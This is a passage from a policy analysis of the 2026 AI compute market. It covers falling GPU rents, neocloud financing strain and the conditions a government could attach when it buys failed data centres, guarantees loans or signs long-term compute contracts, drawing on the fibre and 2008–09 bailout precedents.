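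The note said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s, so "handing back" is too strong. SpaceX was offering the cluster to others from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, which would bring in about $180 million a month. From December, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for all its computing, so the H200s were only a small part of the deal.

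Accounts differ on whether Anthropic will leave SpaceX altogether. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives told financial analysts in November that the agreement would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted much more compute. Both accounts could be partly right if Anthropic is giving up older chips and negotiating for newer ones.

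Ornn's index gives better evidence of easing than either report, because it records completed rentals. By 23 November, the rental price of the B200 had fallen 9% from its peak, the H200's 16% and the B300's 24%. A year's free use of a thousand H200s was worth about $68 million on 11 November and $57 million on 23 November. At SpaceX's price for 2027, it would be worth $44 million. But the B200 still cost 48% more to rent than in late August, and another measure showed the H200's price rising sharply again within days.

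There may also have been a political cause. Parekh points to new curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, which could leave more capacity for American developers. If so, rents could fall without any developer running out of money.

### Telling the two effects apart

Rents alone cannot show whether builders or developers are short of money. The table sets out what each problem would do to other measures.

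| Measure | Builders cannot borrow | Developers run short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for chips already running | rises | falls |
| Share of chips in use | stays high | falls |
| Price quoted now for use next year | above today's rent | below today's rent |
| Prepayments and minimum contracts | sellers ask for more | sellers ask for less |
| Developers' fundraising and spending on compute | holds up | falls early |
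| Unsold servers at Nvidia | increase | increase |

Unsold servers are the least useful sign, because the reports of them in late November would fit a neocloud that could not get a loan as well as one that could not find a tenant. The price of future rentals is more helpful. SpaceX was offering H200s for early 2027 at 23% less than the current rent, which does not suggest that it expected tight credit to cause a shortage by then. It could have expected weak demand or plenty of newer chips.

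Spending data suggest that customers are not generally short of money. In the week to 15 November, companies using Ramp spent 12% more on tokens than a month earlier and used 27% more of them. This is weak evidence, because it covers one good week after three flat months and because Ramp's customers are not the start-ups most likely to run out of cash.

SiliconANGLE does not consider falling GPU rents alarming on their own, since cheaper computing can attract new customers. It would be concerned if rents fell while fewer chips were in productive use and lenders were tightening their terms. By the end of November, rents were below their peaks and credit was tight, but there was no good public figure for how many chips were idle.

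People in the business disagreed about what would come next. SemiAnalysis still expected new Blackwell clusters to be profitable, and Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, expected demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. A senior trader at Goldman Sachs thought oversupply was the biggest medium-term risk. Clarke's forecast calls for some caution because Dell sells servers, but Dell also receives orders months before the machines reach a data centre.

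## What a market downturn would let governments buy or demand

If credit stays tight, some neoclouds will fail and others will need money that private lenders won't provide. Besides offering time on machines they already own, governments could then buy failed data centres, lend to struggling companies or guarantee their loans, or sign long contracts for computing time. What governments could ask for in return depends on whom they are helping. For example, the creditors of a bankrupt neocloud don't have a model, so they can't agree to safety tests of one.

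| The state's role | Who benefits | What they owe the state | Conditions the state could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of a failed data centre | the owner's creditors | nothing once the sale is complete | rules for whoever uses the machines afterwards |
| Lender or guarantor | a neocloud or a frontier developer | repayment or a fee, perhaps shares | terms in the loan agreement, until the borrower repays |
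| Long-term customer | a neocloud or a frontier developer | computing time, or the use of a model | terms in the contract, while the state keeps buying |

### Buying failed data centres

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out the most developed plan for buying data centres. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, starts from the gap between the industry's spending and its income. J.P. Morgan expects $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimates that the industry needs $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $17 billion in 2025. The gap has since narrowed, as Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but it is still very wide.

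In the interview *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali expects neoclouds to be among the first to fail in a crash, along with companies that exist only to own a single data centre. Courts might then auction their buildings and chips, and sometimes their power plants, at very low prices. Congress could authorise the national laboratories, which already run supercomputers, and the states' AI clusters to bid, and the National AI Research Resource could share out the computing time. Ramzanali describes this as a way to get useful public infrastructure "on the cheap".

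A government that bought existing machines from creditors would not have to depend on corporate donors, unlike the American pilot, and would avoid most of the wait for a new machine. The purchase itself would give it no leverage, because the creditors would have no further dealings with it once paid. Any leverage would come later, over the people who wanted to use the machines.

In a deep enough crash, a government could afford a cluster large enough to interest a frontier developer. Supplying a tenth of Anthropic's computing in spring 2026 would have taken about 128,000 accelerators. These would cost $6.4 billion at $50,000 each, but $1.6 billion at a quarter of that price, roughly the cost of six machines like Isambard-AI. But if accelerators were that cheap because few people wanted them, Anthropic could rent from dozens of owners short of customers and would have no reason to accept a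 government's conditions.

Ramzanali also mentions the Public Compute Redeployment Program, which Pranav Nathan and Melanie Hsieh proposed in March 2026. Companies would lease their spare computing power to government-owned systems, but would keep the chips and bear the loss in value as they aged. At the October 2025 contract price, leasing a thousand H100s for a year would cost the government $14.9 million, compared with about $50 million to buy them new. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, their owner would gain from any rent above running costs, so the price could be much lower.

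A lease could also require the owner to report how many of its chips are idle, which would be a small burden. Officials need that figure to tell a shortage of credit from a shortage of customers.

### What became of the fibre networks

The closest precedent is the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. As in AI, suppliers financed some of the demand. Ramzanali notes that the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco provided over $10 billion in finance for customers to buy their products. When the boom ended, there was far more cable than traffic. Global Crossing, which had listed assets of $22.4 billion, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean state-backed company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

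Public-interest buyers benefited too. In 2003 American universities founded National LambdaRail, which took long leases on unused fibre and built a national research network. Ramzanali proposes something very similar for data centres.

The American government imposed conditions on Global Crossing's buyer without spending anything, because it could block the sale on security grounds. Before approving the sale, the security agencies made the company sign an agreement on who could control and access the network. A government could do the same when a foreign company wants to buy a failed data centre. It could demand security measures or reports on large training runs, though probably not tests of models owned by the data centre's customers.

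Second-hand chips are a much worse purchase than second-hand fibre-optic cable. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, costs little to keep when unused, and can be given more capacity by changing the equipment at each end. An H100 falls further behind newer chips every year and needs power and cooling whenever it is running.

The building and its grid connection are more like fibre, because a later owner can install new chips. A new connection can take years, so a government might do well to buy a site with old chips and a good power supply, if it has the money to replace the chips later.

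### How cheaply the state can borrow

A government can usually borrow more cheaply than a neocloud. If an accelerator costs P dollars and the owner repays a loan for the whole amount in n equal yearly instalments at an interest rate of i, the cost per hour is

P × i / [8,760 × (1 − (1 + i)^−n)]

The table applies this to a $50,000 accelerator over four years, excluding power, staff and all other costs. The 5% rate is about what Meta was paying on its bonds in July 2026. The others are the rates on CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan and on its unsecured bonds in July and October.

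| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Cost per hour if always busy | Cost per busy hour at 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14,101 | $1.61 | $2.01 |
| 5.9% | $14,397 | $1.64 | $2.05 |
| 10% | $15,774 | $1.80 | $2.25 |
| 15% | $17,513 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

A state borrowing at 5% would save 39 cents an hour per accelerator compared with a neocloud borrowing at 15%, or $3.4 million a year on a thousand accelerators. It would save only 3 cents an hour per accelerator compared with a neocloud backed by Meta.

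A badly run public cluster could easily lose this advantage. If the state's accelerators are busy 80% of the time and the neocloud's are always busy, both pay about $2 per busy hour. India's programme was using only 22% of the chips providers had committed to it. The price of the chip also matters more than the interest rate, since even an interest-free loan would leave a cost of $1.43 an hour. A private buyer who gets a 20% discount on chips can match the state's hourly cost while paying 15% interest.

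The state's lower rate doesn't make the project safer. Investors lend to a government at 5% because taxpayers will repay them whether or not the chips earn anything. If rents collapse, the government is left with the same unprofitable machines a neocloud would have had. Part of the 39 cents therefore reflects a risk that taxpayers take on without being paid.

### Two reasons for a low price

Suppose a buyer expects an accelerator to earn $1.50 an hour for four years, after running costs. A private investor who needs a 15% annual return would pay up to about $37,500 for it. A government that needs only 5% could pay $46,600 and break even. When credit is tight but rents are good, the government can therefore buy a machine for less than it is worth to the public.

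If customers disappear and expected earnings fall to 50 cents an hour, the private investor would pay only $12,500. The government would get a much lower price, but the GPU hours would also be worth much less to any developer it wanted to bargain with. A state that wants leverage should therefore prefer to buy when builders can't borrow, even though prices would be lower after a collapse in demand. It can wait for those lower prices if it mainly wants to support university research.

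Ramzanali warns government bidders against pushing up the price of stranded assets. In the example with good rents, two public bodies bidding against each other could raise the price per accelerator from $37,500 to $46,600. The extra $9,100, or $91 million on 10,000 accelerators, would go to the failed company's creditors. Having a single public bidder could avoid most of this extra cost. Not announcing a purchase programme in advance would also help, because lenders who expect the state to buy their collateral will lend more freely before the crash.

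### Obstacles to buying

The short remaining life of used chips matters less if the price reflects it. A used accelerator bought for $10,000 with two years left costs 61 cents an hour at 5% interest, excluding electricity. But some of the chips will fail in that time, and an old chip does less work per hour than a new one. A government should budget for two years of computing, and then for either replacing the chips or closing the site.

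A government that bought a bankrupt data centre would still have to pay its full running costs. On 2025 figures, electricity for 10,000 H100s costs about $12 million a year. Power, staff and other running costs add at least a third to the cost of building Isambard-AI. The staff may also be hard to keep. Lockwood argues in *government's role in AI* that governments can't match industry on data centres, partly because politics influences where they build and partly because paying customers demand faster progress than public researchers do. Buying a commercial site avoids the first problem. The national laboratories could help with the second, but they would have to take over a network they had not designed.

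A data centre with a good tenant is unlikely to be stranded. If it is for sale anyway because its owner borrowed too much, the buyer will normally take over the existing contracts and can't add safety conditions to them. With contracts like CoreWeave's, a new owner might have to wait about three years to renegotiate. Meanwhile, the government would collect steady rent but have little compute to give away. It could immediately use only sites without tenants, and some of those would lack good chips or a fast network.

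Bankruptcy can also take up much of a chip's useful life. Global Crossing's sale closed nearly two years after the company filed for bankruptcy. In 2009, General Motors sold its main business about 40 days after filing, but the government was financing the bankruptcy and had agreed to the plan beforehand. A government that wants chips while they are still useful therefore needs money and a buyer in place before the owner fails.

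American lenders have another advantage at these auctions, because a lender with a claim on the chips can usually bid the debt it holds instead of cash. In the example of a five-year, $40,000 chip loan at 6%, the owner still owes $25,400 per accelerator after two years, and the lender could bid up to that amount without new money. The lender would let the government win only if the government offered more than the lender expected to earn by renting out the chips or selling them later.

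A crash would also strain public budgets. According to Ramzanali, AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, so a collapse in that investment would cut tax revenue. Ramzanali also proposes expanding unemployment insurance and creating a public jobs programme. A finance minister would have to weigh buying a thousand used accelerators against funding these programmes. Leasing accelerators would be easier to defend than buying them, because the government could stop after a year.

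### OpenAI's request for a guarantee

A loan guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower doesn't. It costs the government nothing at first, which makes it attractive when budgets are tight. In early November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company hoped the federal government would help guarantee the financing of chips for its data centres, according to The Star's *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025).

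Friar soon withdrew the remark, saying that the word "backstop" had muddied the point. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says he doesn't want the government to bail out OpenAI* (2025) quotes Sacks as saying that America had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. He said the government wanted to make permitting and power generation easier instead.

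Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories. But OpenAI had also been seeking other public money. *The Big AI State*, a January 2026 policy brief by Chen for the research group Data & Society, describes a 27 October letter in which OpenAI asked the White House to extend an existing tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would lower the cost of capital.

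Unlike a few thousand free accelerators, a loan guarantee could matter to a frontier developer. OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of four-year loans from 7% to 5%, the borrower would save $1.3 billion a year. In spring 2026, a condition that cost Anthropic 0.5% of its revenue would have come to about $230 million a year. A company of that size could accept several such conditions in return for the guarantee and still save money overall.

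The loan would also put taxpayers' money at risk. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the borrower would default early and the government would lose half of the $100 billion, the expected loss would be $5 billion, almost as much as the borrower would save over four years. If the true risk were higher, the safety conditions would cost taxpayers more than the developer gained from the loan.

Private guarantees also limit what a government can ask for in return for its own. OpenAI got Nvidia's guarantee for its Ohio campus without having to accept government testing. In a downturn, Nvidia's sales would fall and it might stop offering such guarantees. A government guarantee would then be worth more to developers because they would have fewer alternatives.

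### Conditions that a lender could enforce

The government has the most bargaining power before it signs. It could require a developer to set up outside testing before the guarantee takes effect, just as Nvidia's guarantee takes effect only once land, power and financing are under way. Afterwards, it can't simply cancel the guarantee if the developer breaks a promise, because lenders would charge much more if they could lose their protection through someone else's misconduct. The agreement therefore needs penalties that fall on the borrower, such as a higher fee or the transfer of shares. With a direct loan, the government can also pay in stages and withhold the next payment.

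If the borrower is a neocloud, the government could ask it, as conditions of the loan, to reserve some GPU hours for researchers, check who its customers are and report very large training runs. The neocloud could put these terms into new contracts, but it could hardly make Anthropic submit a model to outside testers, because a developer with that much to spend could rent elsewhere.

Chen's main criticism of American policy is that the public takes on the risk of private AI spending without sharing the reward. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support data-centre projects with loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and long-term purchase agreements. By January 2026 the White House had not announced further details. Chen also examines the shares that the government had bought in technology suppliers:

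- It paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, but took no seats on the board.
- It paid $400 million for 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them. That deal barred the company from buying back its own shares.

The MP Materials deal shows that the government can get a binding commitment when it wants one, but such a deal can be expensive. The Defense Department agreed to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years at double the market rate.

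Chen would use public ownership to obtain board seats, vetoes and commitments to workers, which could give a government more lasting influence than a single test before release. But a minority board seat would not by itself let government experts examine a model. If the government wants to test models, the agreement should specify who may test, which models they may see and what happens if they find a problem. Chen also notes that the government might influence a company just by threatening to sell its shares. The threat would work best when the share price was already weak, though selling then would also cost taxpayers the most.

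### What the rescues of 2008–09 obtained

In October 2008 the US Treasury agreed to buy $125 billion of preferred shares from nine large banks. The shares paid a dividend of 5% for five years and 9% after that, and the Treasury received rights to buy ordinary shares at a fixed price. The banks had to limit executive pay but did not have to lend any particular amount. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* calls the terms of the 2008 rescues extremely favourable to the companies.

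The bailout conditions bound banks only as long as they needed the money. Congress tightened the pay limits in February 2009, and in June ten large banks repaid $68 billion. Once the banks could raise money elsewhere, they could escape the rules by repaying the government. An AI developer would probably also repay its loan when investors returned. A government that wanted safety conditions to outlast the loan would need a separate contract or a law.

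The carmakers accepted much more. The government lent to General Motors and Chrysler in the winter of 2008–09 on condition that they produced plans to become viable. It rejected the plans and asked General Motors' chief executive to resign, which he did. After General Motors went bankrupt, the government owned about 61% of the new company. The Italian carmaker Fiat could increase its stake in Chrysler by meeting targets, including building a car in America that travelled 40 miles on a gallon of petrol. A government could use similar targets and rewards for safety testing.

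The government could set these terms because nobody else would lend to the carmakers on the necessary scale. Frontier developers have wealthier backers. Ramzanali counts over $350 billion in cash and similar assets at the hyperscalers, several of which own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. The carmakers also made the products that the government wanted to change, whereas the first companies to fail in an AI crash would probably be neoclouds. Rescuing them would give the government little influence over the models running on their chips.

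Banks are also a poor comparison because their depositors can all demand their money at once and a failure can spread within days. Ramzanali points out that a bank run on OpenAI or Anthropic is impossible. Losses on AI debt could still reach pension funds and insurers, which supply much of the money behind private loans. Ramzanali thinks this could turn an AI crash into an economy-wide crisis. Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets report, thinks the risk of contagion is much smaller than with banks and that other policies could deal with it better.

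This disagreement affects how hard a government can bargain. If officials believe that a developer's failure would cause a recession, their threat to refuse help is not credible, and the developer can hold out for easy terms. Sacks's first statement, that other companies would take a failed developer's place, put the government in a strong position. Weeks later, he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that the country couldn't afford to go backwards. After that warning, a developer would have much less reason to accept tough conditions.

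### Help without conditions

Governments may also grant companies concessions without getting anything in return. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Overt bailouts provide cash or guarantees, while covert ones help companies through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. The paper counts as covert bailouts both a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and an exemption from key securities rules for some data-centre debt.

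Calling the bill a bailout is contentious, since permits can also help solvent companies and meet a real need for power. But builders value faster approval highly, and once Congress grants it to everyone, officials can't offer it to one developer in exchange for testing. According to Raskin (2026) in *Comments from the Editors*, the bill does require data-centre companies to pay for the energy they take from the grid.

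Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, fears that a financial rescue would follow the same pattern. The Fed can lend to companies in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and Raskin argues that the Trump administration could use such powers to help its allies without asking Congress. But since 2010 the Fed has had to make emergency loans through programmes open to many borrowers, which limits its discretion. A programme with uniform terms for a whole industry is also a poor way to obtain testing from particular developers.

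Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public rescue should lead to public ownership. Ownership would give the state the most control, but also make it responsible for the company's debts and contracts. Most developers would try existing investors first, and would accept public ownership only if their other choices were worse.

### The state as a long-term customer

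In November 2025, Altman said a "strategic national reserve of computing power" makes sense if it benefits the government and not private companies, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. The Decoder reported that he was also open to low-interest public loans for such projects on the same condition.

In June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) had made a similar proposal, with a clearer benefit for private builders. Its "American AI Leadership Reserve" would use long-term contracts to secure the computing power America needed to keep its lead. OpenAI compared these to the multi-decade contracts that secure electricity for its own Stargate data centres. The reserve's contracts would also reassure investors, including foreign funds with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest.

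On the loan terms in the previous section, a neocloud could borrow $14,600 more per chip if a creditworthy government signed such a contract for five years instead of three. A neocloud that could not otherwise build would concede a lot to get that contract. It might reserve hours for universities at a fixed price, let the government inspect its security and agree to report how much of the cluster was in use.

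The government would also take on the risk that rental prices fall. If it agreed to pay $2.74 an hour for each of 10,000 H100s and the market price then fell to $1.70, it would pay $91 million a year more than the market rate. Ramzanali worries that a government overpaying for a service under this kind of contract would be giving the industry a slow bailout. A price that follows the market, with a minimum high enough to repay the loan, would reduce the overpayment. India's plan to buy five years of time on 10,000 new accelerators carries the same risk.

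By May 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff, under government control, on which agencies could run frontier models. The main example in the letter to congressional leaders from OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026) is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that ran OpenAI's o3 model. Lehane also cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. If spent entirely on accelerators at $50,000 each, that would buy 180,000, or 33 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

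The letter compares strategic compute to America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve, but acknowledges that they differ. A government can store oil for years and sell it in an emergency, but it can't store unused GPU-hours, and this difference is especially important for bargaining. A compute reserve would have to run every day and have a plan for displacing its normal users in an emergency. Researchers could use it in quiet times, but a developer would pay little for hours that the government might take back at any moment.

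The reserve would also make the government a customer for OpenAI's models. The government could refuse to buy or run a model until its own experts had tested it, which would give it reliable access for testing the versions it uses. It would have less influence over what the developer sells to everyone else, because even $9 billion is less than Anthropic took in during the second quarter of 2026.

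### When computing time can replace money

Free computing time helps developers most when they have useful work to run, too little money and no other way to get machines. Each of these conditions can change separately in a downturn. For example, rental prices may fall while a start-up still can't afford them.

In May, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that the chip shortage gave the United States more leverage. It also warned that rising prices could shut out researchers, and asked Congress for much more money for the National AI Research Resource. High prices create both effects, because a university that can't afford to rent compute gains more from state compute than a company that can.

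In a glut, cash is more useful to a struggling developer than computing time, since it can buy cheap hours or pay wages. A government with idle machines may still prefer to offer hours on them, because nobody would pay much for those hours and giving them away costs little beyond electricity. The government will get few concessions from the developer in return.

The table shows what a year's use of 64 H100s would be worth at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour and at 50 cents an hour, a hypothetical price for a severe glut. A start-up that would not have rented at the market price would value the hours at less than that price.

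| Market | Value of the hours | Can compute replace money? | What the government could best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rents, cash-rich developers | $1.5 million | Only if money can't get machines quickly | Large clusters that are already running, or faster permits |
| High rents, cash-poor developers | up to $1.5 million | Yes, for companies and researchers with work ready to run | Computing time in exchange for testing, openness or reporting |
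| Low rents, cash-rich developers | $280,000 | No, because they can easily rent elsewhere | Little to developers; it can buy or lease cheap machines for public research |
| Low rents, cash-poor developers | up to $280,000 | Only for the computing bill, not for wages or debts | Loans, guarantees or purchases with conditions, plus any idle hours |
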